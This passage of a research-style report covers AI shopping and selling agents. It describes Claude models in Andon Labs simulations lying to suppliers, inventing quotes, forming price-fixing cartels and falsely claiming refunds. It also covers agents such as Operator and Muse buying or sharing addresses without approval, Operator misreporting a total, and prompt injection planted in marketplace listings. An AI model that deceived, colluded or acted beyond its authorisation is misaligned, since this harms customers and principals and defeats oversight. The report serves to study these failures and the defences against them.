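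The most detailed early examples concern Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. According to the website Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings, the model got a 40% price cut by telling a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. In fact, it had also bought from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. It also invented competing quotes, and at the end of the year it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies. In the Arena, it organised a cartel with all three of its competitors.

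Andon Labs found similar behaviour in Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, including false claims that they had paid refunds. Opus 4.8 stopped deceiving suppliers and customers, as far as Andon Labs could tell, but still occasionally fixed prices. In one run it considered whether an agreement with its competitors counted as collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it turned down such agreements, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused them on ethical grounds.

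Its successor, Claude Fable 5, was worse in this respect. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor that didn't exist, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so it could dictate the rival's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted these proposals and GPT-5.5 never did.

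Five runs are very few, so Andon Labs also ran other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But its emails were also more than twice as likely to be about coordination, so the number of emails doesn't fully explain the difference.

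Fable 5's recorded reasoning shows that in one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that it could pass off as "market stabilization". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed minimum prices. Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, and invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. Across six Arena runs it refunded customers a total of $8.54. TechFeed noted that Anthropic had announced only days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models.

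How much this matters for real shops depends partly on whether the models would treat real people the same way. They often realised that they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Perhaps the models were only playing a game and would be honest with real customers. But an agent on a real marketplace also sees only text, so one that is willing to cheat simulated customers could mistake a real customer for a simulated one.

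Awareness of the simulation also can't fully explain Fable 5's behavior, because the model refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. The model's training may also have dealt with fraud more thoroughly than with price-fixing.

Misconduct wasn't necessary for a good score. Fable 5 finished behind both of its more restrained competitors in the Arena, and GPT-5.6 Sol beat Opus 5. A principal therefore has little reason to think that a less scrupulous agent will earn more overall, even though individual lies did save money, such as the one that won Opus 4.6 a 40% discount. For the lens agent, "maximise profit" is probably a worse instruction than one that also forbids conduct such as inventing other offers or hiding a scratch.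 Wang and colleagues' simulated second-hand market supports this, since agents there rarely overstated an item's condition when told to describe it truthfully.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs' most ambitious real-world test is a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Rent over the three years comes to $270,000, so Luna would have to earn much of it for the shop to last on its original budget. The founders say they want to find out what AI managers can and can't do, not to build a chain of shops.

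Luna chose the products and prices. It also had a phone, email, internet access and the shop's cameras, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. It found painters and other contractors on Yelp, hired them, gave them instructions by phone and paid them. It also advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and chose the staff, though it didn't always tell candidates at the start that it was an AI. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) explains that Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. People at the company can therefore correct Luna's worst decisions about employees. The employees do all the physical work.

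The first weeks went badly. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported large unnecessary orders and problems with employee schedules. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and assigned too few people to the busy weekend, until the team discussed it and changed the plan. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a republished New York Times account, described a reporter's visit in April, when the shop had empty front windows, no signs and no price tags. The stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. Luna seems to have chosen products that were plausible individually, without a plan for the shop as a whole.

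The early figures were also poor. Particle.news reported that Luna had spent about $15,000 on inventory and taken about $2,000 in sales. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, put the loss at about $13,000. That equals inventory spending minus sales, so it may include the full cost of unsold candles but leave out rent and wages.

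Luna calculated that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even. Rent is $250 a day, based on a 30-day month, and one eight-hour shift at $20 an hour would cost another $160. That leaves $90 to replace goods that sold for $500, so the estimate looks too low, unless it left out some of these costs. Luna also expected to turn a profit within three months, which the founders considered unlikely.

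Luna continued to forget things. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August it dismissed an employee who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy for such cases but had to be reminded of it. This looks like the same weakness Claudius showed a year and several models earlier, when it returned to its discounts within days of abolishing them. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) linked to a local news site's report of a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

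### Simulated profits and real losses

The simulated shops multiplied their money, while the real ones mostly lost money or made modest profits. The setting explains part of the difference. A simulated vending machine needs no sales staff, its customers buy according to a formula, and its stock matches the software's records. Luna has to attract customers to a physical shop and pay San Francisco rent. The vending machines at Anthropic and the Journal also used older models than those at the top of the leaderboard.

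The agents also failed in opposite ways. Claudius gave refunds, credits and free goods to almost anyone who asked, whereas Opus 5 paid hardly any refunds. The simulation's harsher instructions and newer models may each explain some of this. The customers also differed, since Claudius's could spend hours chatting, joking and arguing with it. A principal who tests an agent only in simulation might therefore guard against dishonesty and overlook excessive generosity, or do the reverse after watching it only in a friendly office.

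Each real shop was also a single case, without a human-run shop for comparison. Claudius's record doesn't show how much of its loss came from the model, because a person would also struggle to sell $3 cola beside a fridge of free cola. A person would surely not have accepted the story about the Soviet vending machine, but might still have lost money in a newsroom where customers paid on the honour system. One shop's results also don't show how the next would do. Even in the simulation, where every run starts the same way, scores vary enough that Andon Labs has to average five of them.

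Human help also makes the results harder to interpret. Employees stocked the shelves, stopped the onion contract and corrected Luna's staffing, but none of the published accounts gives the full cost of this work. If an agent earns $15 a day but needs an hour of a person's help each day, it is probably losing money once that hour is counted as a cost, as it is under K in the profit formula. A fairer test would give several agents and several people the same budget, location and suppliers, assign them to shops at random, and charge each shop for every hour of outside help.

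## How sellers, platforms and fraudsters exploit a buying agent

The people who talked Claudius into giving them free goods were mostly colleagues and journalists, and the Journal sent the PlayStation back. An agent that trades lenses on public marketplaces would deal with strangers, who would be unlikely to return anything. How they can exploit it depends on what they control: a listing, the order of the search results, one side of a conversation, or the names and credentials that a payment relies on.

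*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey, sorts the threats into five groups. An attacker can corrupt the agent's reasoning or tools, get an unauthorised payment through, abuse the trust between agents, or manipulate the market. The fifth threat is that any of these attacks can also put the principal in breach of regulations. The survey draws on 142 works, 37 from academic databases and the rest found by following references and collecting documents such as payment specifications and industry reports.

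They then divided a trading agent into layers, including the model's reasoning, its tools, the custody of its money and the settlement of payments. For each pair of layers, they asked whether an attacker who broke into one could do harm in the other without facing that layer's defences. They found 12 routes of attack. In the lens trade, a dishonest listing could mislead the model into requesting an $80 payment. The payment software would confirm that the agent has permission and is within its limit, then pay the fraudster.

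The evidence is stronger for some of the 12 routes than for others. Mao and colleagues separate direct evidence (a confirmed incident, a working demonstration or an experiment) from inferences based on related work, and they mark three routes as more speculative. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Two people independently classified 30 examples by where the attack starts and where it does harm. Their agreement scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. However, the score covers only the 17 examples that both had fully labelled.

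The survey concentrates on payments made over blockchains or directly between programs, and mostly leaves out card payments. A cardholder can dispute a charge, but blockchain payments are generally final, so the lens agent's principal might recover money that a cryptocurrency trader would lose.

### Instructions hidden in a listing

In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a page, listing or message so that a model will follow it as an instruction. This works because the principal's orders and the seller's description reach the model as parts of one text. The software can label the parts, and developers train models to respect the labels, but a model can still follow an instruction from the wrong part. Ordinary payment software doesn't have this weakness because it stores the merchant's name in a separate field, and if the software is sound, no wording in that field can change the amount.

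The agent can't ignore text written by strangers, because that text contains facts it needs. The seller may be the only person who knows that a lens's aperture sticks in cold weather. Honest sellers also make requests that a buyer should follow, such as asking for a message before payment because they are away until Friday. A filter that deleted every command would delete these requests too, and it would miss an attacker's instruction phrased as a statement of fact.

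After reading the planted text, the agent may skip its usual comparison, reveal the principal's address or ask to pay someone else. A payment system that pays only sellers on the marketplace would block a transfer to an outsider, but not the purchase of a worthless lens from a marketplace seller, since the principal authorised the agent to buy lenses there. Six such purchases at the agent's limit of $82.83 each would use nearly all of its $500. The text can also do damage later if the agent copies it into its notes and rereads it the following week.

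One partial defence is to split the work between two models. The first reads the listing but has no tools, and it fills in a form with the asking price, the lens type and any stated faults. The second receives only the form and decides whether to buy. This makes it much harder for an instruction hidden in the listing to reach the model that can pay, provided the form has no free-text fields. But the form leaves out details that nobody planned for, and it doesn't filter out false claims.

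Mao and colleagues propose combining firmer instructions to the model with authorisation checks on payments, checks on where tools come from, verifiable identities and market-wide safeguards. Firmer instructions are the easiest to try, but in the experiments described earlier they did not remove position bias or keep buyers' budgets fully hidden. The newsroom trial showed that a second copy of the model is not a reliable check either.

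The line between prompt injection and ordinary salesmanship is blurry. Some of the rewritten descriptions in ACES greatly increased a product's sales, though none contained hidden instructions. A reseller's agent is exposed to both tactics when it buys, through messages from sellers, and when it sells, through messages from customers.

### When the marketplace sells the top places

A marketplace controls which listings the agent sees first. It can rank them by how well they suit the buyer, or by how much sellers pay. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) models what happens when marketplaces and sellers both learn to profit from an agent's biases. The results are predictions from a simulation that doesn't include a language model.

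The simulated market has one marketplace, six sellers whose products differ in quality, and one buying agent. The marketplace decides how much sellers' payments count in its ranking, which products get a badge, and whether to show a decoy, a poor option that makes another look better. Sellers decide how hard to push in their descriptions and how much to pay for prominence. The agent gives each product a score:

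U = αq − βp + B

Here q is quality, p is price, and α and β are the weights the agent gives them. B is the sum of the agent's biases, which add points for a place among the first three products, a badge and a persuasive description. The description adds more points when the product is in a visible position. As in the ACES model, a higher score means a higher chance of a sale.

The marketplace and the sellers improve their strategies by Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions have brought good results. They never communicate or observe each other's strategies. Each simulation lasts 20,000 rounds, and Affonso averages the results from the last 40% of rounds across 100 simulations. The buyer's gain is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

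| Who learns to exploit the agent | Buyer's average gain | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | n/a |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Marketplace only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Both | 0.191 | −37.1% |

When both sides learn, buyers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects added up, because each side makes the other's strategy more harmful. Under a ranking by quality, the best sellers have the highest margins and can spend the most on persuasion, so persuasion steers the agent towards good products. Once the marketplace gives weight to payments, weak sellers can buy the positions where persuasion works best, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

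Affonso calls this vertical tacit collusion, because the marketplace and the sellers operate at different levels of the market and reach the result without an agreement. "Collusion" may be too strong a word, since neither side adjusts to what the other does. Affonso argues that competition authorities, which normally look for evidence of coordination, would find none here.

In a separate test with fixed rankings, sellers' persuasion helped buyers when payments made up no more than 67% of the ranking. When payments alone determined the ranking, persuasion cut the buyer's gain by 69.2%. Affonso describes this as a switch with no intermediate stage, but the test included no values between 67% and 100%, so the harm could begin anywhere in that range and might increase gradually.

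The size of the loss also depends heavily on the assumed biases. Affonso set the effect of position at eight to ten times that of ordinary differences in quality and price, based on the ACES results for older models. Position bias alone produced a 29.4% loss. Much of its dominance seems to follow from that assumption, although Affonso presents it as a finding. Still, the harm persisted in most of the 82 variations Affonso tried, including eight learning methods, and disappeared only when the agent had no biases.

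The comparison market is also unusually fair, because it ranks only by quality and its sellers don't manipulate anything. Many real marketplaces already sell prominent places, so their customers might lose less than 37% by switching to agents. But the reassuring result for sellers may not last, because it requires good sellers to outspend bad ones on persuasion, and anyone can now have an AI model rewrite a listing for almost nothing.

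Even so, the model's results are a reason for a principal to address position bias first. Without that bias, persuasive descriptions left the simulated buyers 10.3% better off than in the fair market. Shuffling the results before they reach the agent, as described earlier for ACES, would remove much of the advantage sellers pay for, though it can't restore offers the marketplace has left out. A reseller needs this more than most buyers because its margins are thin.

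The company that supplies the agent may have similar incentives, and shuffling the marketplace's results wouldn't prevent it from acting on them. Six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, raised this concern about suppliers in *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, published on 22 September 2026. According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), the banks warn that a supplier might favour products that pay it a higher commission, or choices that need less computation.

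### Sellers who know more than the buyer

In a conversation, a dishonest seller can adapt to the agent's replies. Bansal and colleagues found that businesses could manipulate some of the agents in their simulated market. A seller on a real marketplace might persuade an agent to pay outside the site for a small discount. The agent's user would then lose the marketplace's buyer protection and might never receive the item.

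Some lies are hard to detect even after the deal. Suppose the lens agent sends a lens for repair, and the technician charges for taking it apart to remove fungus. The lens comes back clean, but neither the agent nor its principal can tell whether a simple wipe would have been enough. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. A hidden fault in a used lens is a less serious problem, because the buyer usually finds it eventually.

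Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, tested how agents behave in such markets. Each market had four sellers and four buyers, all copies of GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a big problem, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both. A buyer whose problem was fixed received 10 points minus the price, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6 points.

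With no rules, a seller could cheat by providing too little treatment, providing too much, or charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one. Under a second set of rules, buyers could verify which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. Under a third, sellers were liable and had to fix the problem. Erlei and Meub also varied the sellers' objective. Some sellers had none, while others were to pursue their own profit, avoid unequal outcomes, or maximize the total gain.

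When the agents met only once, most markets broke down because buyers stayed away, except in markets with liability and those where sellers pursued the total gain. Sellers given no objective behaved much like those told to pursue their own profit, and tried to cheat when they could. Telling sellers to care about fairness or the total gain almost eliminated dishonesty in these single encounters.

In markets that ran for 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers took part, but sellers without a social objective kept cheating. Inequality-averse sellers almost never provided too little treatment, though they often provided too much. Letting buyers recognise a seller who had cheated them before had no consistent effect on the market's total gain. But each buyer knew only its own history with a seller, so this isn't evidence against marketplaces' public ratings.

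The buyers' main mistake was to look at prices without considering how those prices would affect the seller's behavior. Suppose buyers can verify the treatment, and one seller charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. This seller earns 1 point either way and has no reason to lie, so a buyer gains 5 on average. A second seller charges 3 and 6. This seller earns nothing on the expensive treatment and will always give the cheap one, which leaves the buyer's problem unfixed half the time. The buyer's average gain drops to 2, despite the lower price for the expensive treatment.

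That is still better than the 1.6 points from staying out, which helps explain how cheated buyers could come out ahead. Erlei and Meub compared their results with an earlier laboratory experiment on people. In the agents' markets, far more buyers took part, prices were lower and a few sellers won most of the business. Much of the gain moved from sellers to buyers, especially when sellers had social objectives. Some sellers cut their prices so low that a real business couldn't have survived for long.

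The experiment used one model and only 15 markets for each 16-round condition, so its exact results may not carry over to other agents. The findings are also of limited help to a buyer, because the buyer's principal can't choose the seller's objective. Liability is a more promising protection, since it worked without the buyer having to spot a lie. For the lens agent, the nearest equivalent is probably a marketplace guarantee that refunds the buyer when an item isn't as described.

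### Fake shops and stolen credentials

A fraudster can also pretend to be someone the agent or the payment system trusts. The Paypers' *Know your merchant* reports that Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service, found fake sites posing as established British retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. The finding doesn't show how many people paid these sites. An agent that bought from one could lose the purchase price, and if it entered a card number, the fraudster could also use the card elsewhere.

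Signed mandates can show that a principal authorised a purchase, but not that the shop is genuine. The Paypers' article argues that the payment industry is investing heavily in verifying agents as buyers and has almost nothing comparable for verifying merchants.

Fraudsters may also impersonate agents or take over real ones. A bank that can't tell a customer's agent from a criminal's has to block both or accept more fraud, as American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* points out. A takeover is potentially worse for the principal because the payments come from a system with valid permission to spend. A spending limit caps the loss at whatever the agent has left to spend.

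The six banks also see risks in how legitimate agents handle payments. According to Reuters' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* (2026), these include agents that ask for card details and enter them directly into websites, and agents that steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes another complaint, that "disputes processes do not involve all relevant parties". A dispute over a lens might involve the seller, the marketplace, the bank and the company behind the agent, and the cause of the mistake might appear only in the agent company's records.

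The banks therefore want an auditable record of what the customer asked for, what authority the customer gave, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). To expose a prompt injection, the record would also need to include the text the agent read, because the instruction and the payment could both look normal. The banks' principles are voluntary and have no timetable, though The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that a paper on putting them into practice will follow. The banks also have a commercial interest in the outcome. They object to services that force customers to use a particular digital wallet, and such services could weaken the banks' position in payments.

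The warning describes risks but doesn't measure losses. Visa counted over 450% more posts mentioning "AI Agent" in underground online communities over six months than in the previous six, but talk among criminals is weak evidence of successful theft. The newsroom shop lost real money to people who deceived its agent, although its owners had invited them to try.

The possible losses are growing as more people use buying agents. According to Meta's figures, cited in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026), 10 million people in the US downloaded its Muse agent in 40 days, and the agent's purchases averaged more than $200. Even rare fraud would noticeably reduce the profit of a reseller with thin margins. If one in every hundred $80 lenses never arrived and the agent couldn't get the money back, the expected profit of $2.83 per lens would fall by about 83 cents.

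## When the agent may buy without asking

In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent that controlled its own web browser, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He logged it in to grocery delivery services where he had saved his credit cards. According to his Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. It then switched to the delivery service Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Delivery, a tip and other fees brought the total to $31.43. Fowler had asked only for a search, and he learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. Operator later reported the total as $19.68.

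OpenAI said in its launch announcement, quoted by the technology site Futurism, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that Operator had failed to ask before. OpenAI also promised better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask, so the safeguard evidently depended at least partly on the model's judgement. ChatGPT's later agent mode came with a similar promise to ask before making a purchase, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

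An agent can also overreach when it sells. In September 2026, the YouTuber Matt Robb let Meta's agent Muse manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’* reports that Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all without asking him. The buyer drove for 30 minutes and received an automatic message claiming that Robb was there, but he was out. Robb heard about the arrangement only after the buyer had left.

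This is Robb's account, and Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* notes that his screenshots don't show why Muse treated the pickup as approved. Meta says Muse asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Mint's explanation is that a user can let an agent handle a conversation without approving everything it agrees to. The lens agent would have dozens of such conversations, as both buyer and seller.

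### What a question costs

A simple rule weighs the likely loss from an unwanted purchase against the cost of asking. The agent should buy without asking if

p × L < c

Here p is the chance that the principal would have refused the purchase, L is the loss if the agent makes it anyway, and c is the cost of interrupting the principal. Suppose an interruption costs $2, which is eight minutes at the $15 an hour used earlier. If returning an unwanted item costs the principal $8, the agent can buy without asking as long as p is below 25%. If the item costs $80, can't be returned and is of no use to the principal, p has to be below 2.5%.

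A reseller can recover part of the price of a final-sale lens. In the earlier example, the agent lost $39.80 when it had to clear an $80 lens, so p could be as high as 5%. Only purchases that the principal would have refused at the time count towards p. Failing to sell doesn't by itself make a lens unwanted, because the principal may have been willing to take that risk.

The rule assumes that the principal always recognises a bad purchase when the agent asks. If the principal catches only 60% of bad purchases, asking prevents only 60% of the expected loss, and the limits of 25% and 2.5% rise to about 42% and 4.2%. These higher limits don't mean the purchases are safer. Because asking is less effective, the principal has more reason to look for another kind of check.

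The agent can also skip an item without asking. The lens in the earlier example had an expected profit of $2.83, and asking costs $2, which would use up most of it. Unless the principal's answer helps screen out bad purchases, asking is worthwhile only if the principal is at least 71% likely to say yes. So for ordinary lenses, the agent will usually do better to buy or skip without asking.

If another buyer takes the lens while the agent waits for an answer, the agent loses only the expected profit, not the $80. Even a 50% chance of losing the lens adds just $1.42 to the cost of asking, which raises the limit for a final-sale lens from 5% to about 9%. A seller's warning that someone else is interested is therefore a weak reason to buy without asking. A large expected profit would make it a stronger reason, but unusually large expected profits are also the most likely not to be real.

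### When models hold back

To use the rule, an agent needs some idea of what its principal would refuse. Shimizu and colleagues, whose scale of permission appeared earlier, compared what agents buy with what people would allow.

They began with recurring concerns in customer reviews of clothes on Amazon, such as poor fit, and added similar cases from hotel reviews. For each concern they wrote a base case in which everything favoured a purchase. The item suited the shopper's taste, the product information settled the concern, the price was normal, the shopper could return the item, and there was no hurry. They then changed one detail at a time, such as removing the information about fit, making the sale final, or moving the price close to the shopper's limit. The product and the request stayed the same, so any change in the agent's decision had to come from the altered detail. A few versions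 combined several changes. Each of the 15 base cases had 18 versions, for 270 cases in all.

Fifteen people played the shopper and chose the most they would let the agent do without asking. One judged all 270 cases, and the others judged 60 each. Sixteen models from four companies then decided whether to buy. The researchers also varied the shopper's standing instruction across five levels, from "Only buy if you are confident it is right for me" to "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself".

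The models almost always obeyed an explicit price limit, buying in only 0.4% of cases when the price was 20% above it. Below the limit, the price made little difference. With neutral or permissive instructions, they bought an otherwise suitable item in 91% to 99% of cases, whether it cost 12% or 90% of the limit. If the lens agent behaves the same way with a $100 limit, it will be about as likely to buy a $90 lens as a $12 one, although the $90 lens puts over seven times as much money at risk.

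Missing or conflicting information about the shopper's concern had more effect. Even under the most permissive instruction, the models on average declined to buy about 60% of the clothes in such cases. GPT-5.5 and several Gemini models nearly always declined, while GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini almost never did. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had recorded that the evidence was missing or conflicting.

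The instruction's wording strongly affected how the models handled final sales. They held back from buying 92% of final-sale clothes under the most cautious instruction, but only 17% under the most permissive one. In the example above, a final sale cut the acceptable chance of error from 25% to 2.5%, but a permissive instruction made most of the models ignore that difference.

Shimizu and colleagues also tested bargains by offering the same item at 12% of the shopper's limit, either as an end-of-season clearance from the regular seller or from a new seller with no ratings who gave no reason for the price. The more careful models refused the suspicious version under every instruction, but the others bought it more often as the instruction became more permissive. In a follow-up, the price was normal and only the seller's ratings were missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, the two Gemini 2.5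 models bought in about a quarter of cases, and the least careful models bought in 93% to 100%. Underpriced lenses often come from first-time sellers, so a careful model might reject most of a reseller's good opportunities. A careless model would accept them but would also buy the bad listings.

People were more cautious than the models. Even in the base case, 37 of their 63 answers did not allow the agent to buy automatically, usually because they preferred that it confirm first. When a person had not authorised a purchase, the models still bought 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 87% (Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B) of the time.

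These rates partly reflect the prompt, which said that the shopper didn't want to hear from the models unless necessary and that a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. A more cautious prompt reduced overreach considerably, but the models then refused many purchases that people would have allowed. Changing the wording mostly makes an agent buy more or less overall, without helping it identify which purchases a particular person would want to check.

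### Teaching the agent one person's limits

Shimizu and colleagues gave the agent that information directly by turning each person's answers into a short policy card, with entries such as "confirm first when non-returnable", and adding it to the model's instructions. All sixteen models made fewer unauthorised purchases, with rates falling to between 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 48% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the improvement came from extra caution, since the models missed 36% of the purchases people had authorised, up from 15%. The researchers also wrote the cards from the same cases they used in the test, so the result shows how well the models follow a person's policy but not how well the policy would cover new situations.

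Software outside the model can also learn the limits. For each person, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate the chance of permission from details such as the price and the return policy. After 30 to 40 answers, it correctly predicted whether the median person would allow an automatic purchase in 79% of new cases. Always guessing each person's most common answer would be right about 68% of the time on average, so the gain is useful but modest.

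The learned limits still allowed too much. In the version that adjusted best to clothes and hotels, the person had not authorised about 35% of the purchases it approved. Many of those people would have wanted to confirm first and might then have said yes, so the chance of an unwanted purchase is probably lower than 35%. That chance could be acceptable for items that are cheap to return, but the experiment gives no evidence that it is close to the 2.5% needed for an $80 final sale.

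Training the software on one kind of purchase also helped little with another. For the one person who judged every case, a version trained on clothes or on hotels chose correctly among the three answers 83% to 91% of the time in its own category, but about 32% of the time in the other, which is no better than guessing. A principal would therefore have to train an agent that buys lenses on decisions about lenses.

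Another remedy was a separate, cheaper model that checked each purchase before it went through, reading only the shopper's known concern and the product information. If the information didn't settle the concern, the software turned the purchase into a request for confirmation. The checker caught every purchase made on weak evidence, for all sixteen models, while the agents' own assessments of the evidence would have caught only 60% of them. Under the most permissive instruction, the checker asked for confirmation about a quarter as often as a policy of always asking.

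The checker did much better than Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's shop that approved most requests for lenient treatment. It probably helped that the checker never saw the shopper's instruction to go ahead and had no long conversation with the agent. But its task was also unusually easy, because the researchers had created the weak cases by removing or muddling the information it checked for. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on real listings. It also ignored the return policy and the seller's ratings, so it would approve a well-described lens from a fraudster.

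The human answers also have weaknesses. The participants came from the researchers' own network and were imagining someone else's needs, not spending their own money. Two of them co-wrote the paper and supplied 30% of the answers, although leaving them out hardly changed the main results. Two people who judged the same case agreed only about half the time. Shimizu and colleagues think much of this disagreement reflects lasting personal differences, because a person's other answers partly predict it. But nobody judged the same case twice, so some of it may come from people being inconsistent in their own judgments. Each model also decided from a single prompt, whereas a marketplace seller can keep arguing for hours.

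### What people approve when an agent asks

Most of these safeguards eventually send a doubtful purchase to a person. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied how well people then protect themselves. The study analysed 113 people in the US who worked outside the software industry, each of whom supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks. Yan counts the other seven, which went beyond those tasks, as overreach. They included adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

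One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance and passed the doubtful ones to the user. People in the third group first wrote their own rules for whether the assistant could spend money, send or publish something, delete something, or read private information automatically, only after asking, or never.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
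|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustments, they blocked 20 percentage points less than those who approved every action and 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, though the second difference was no longer reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing the rules took about half a minute, which used up most of the time saved by having fewer requests. The saving would grow over a longer period, since the rules need writing only once.

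The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision until the agent asked. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved most of the requests that followed. In this group, 148 actions that went beyond the task were carried out. Participants had approved 133 of them, and their rules had allowed only 15 automatically. Even for private information, where every proposed action was overreach, only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never".

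It is less clear why these people approved more requests than the other groups. Those who chose "never" didn't see any requests in that category, so the people who did see them were more permissive, but that can't fully explain the difference. Of the 31 people who had chosen to decide on spending case by case, 19 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four in the group had refused both, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 35% for the insurance and 32% for the lounge pass among people who reviewed every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the study didn't test this.

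In the automated review, the model asked the user about all seven actions that went beyond the task and only three of the 11 necessary ones. People still approved 46% of the overreach it flagged. The checking model in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment would face the same problem, because it also asks the user about doubtful purchases.

Not every approval was a mistake, though. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and some people may have wanted the insurance. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its original task, not whether they regretted what they allowed. Some approvals do look inconsistent. People in the rules group received 56 requests for kinds of overreach they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out, and they approved 24. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, or they may have approved them without much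 thought.

The participants risked no real money, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original random sample gave a similar result. No group felt reliably more in control than the others, so a principal can't judge a permission system by how much control they feel they have.

The study also found that people who approved every action spent about eight seconds on each, or about three cents' worth of time at $15 an hour. The rule uses a much higher figure, $2, because a principal has to stop doing something else, while the participants were already watching the assistant, and because checking photographs of a used lens takes more than eight seconds. If an interruption cost 10 cents instead of $2, the agent should ask about a returnable item whenever the chance of an unwanted purchase exceeded 1.25%, rather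 than 25%.

### Too many requests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who gets tired as requests accumulate. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r = 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

once n, the number of requests so far, exceeds C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything, and r never falls below 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches only half of the dangerous actions by the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

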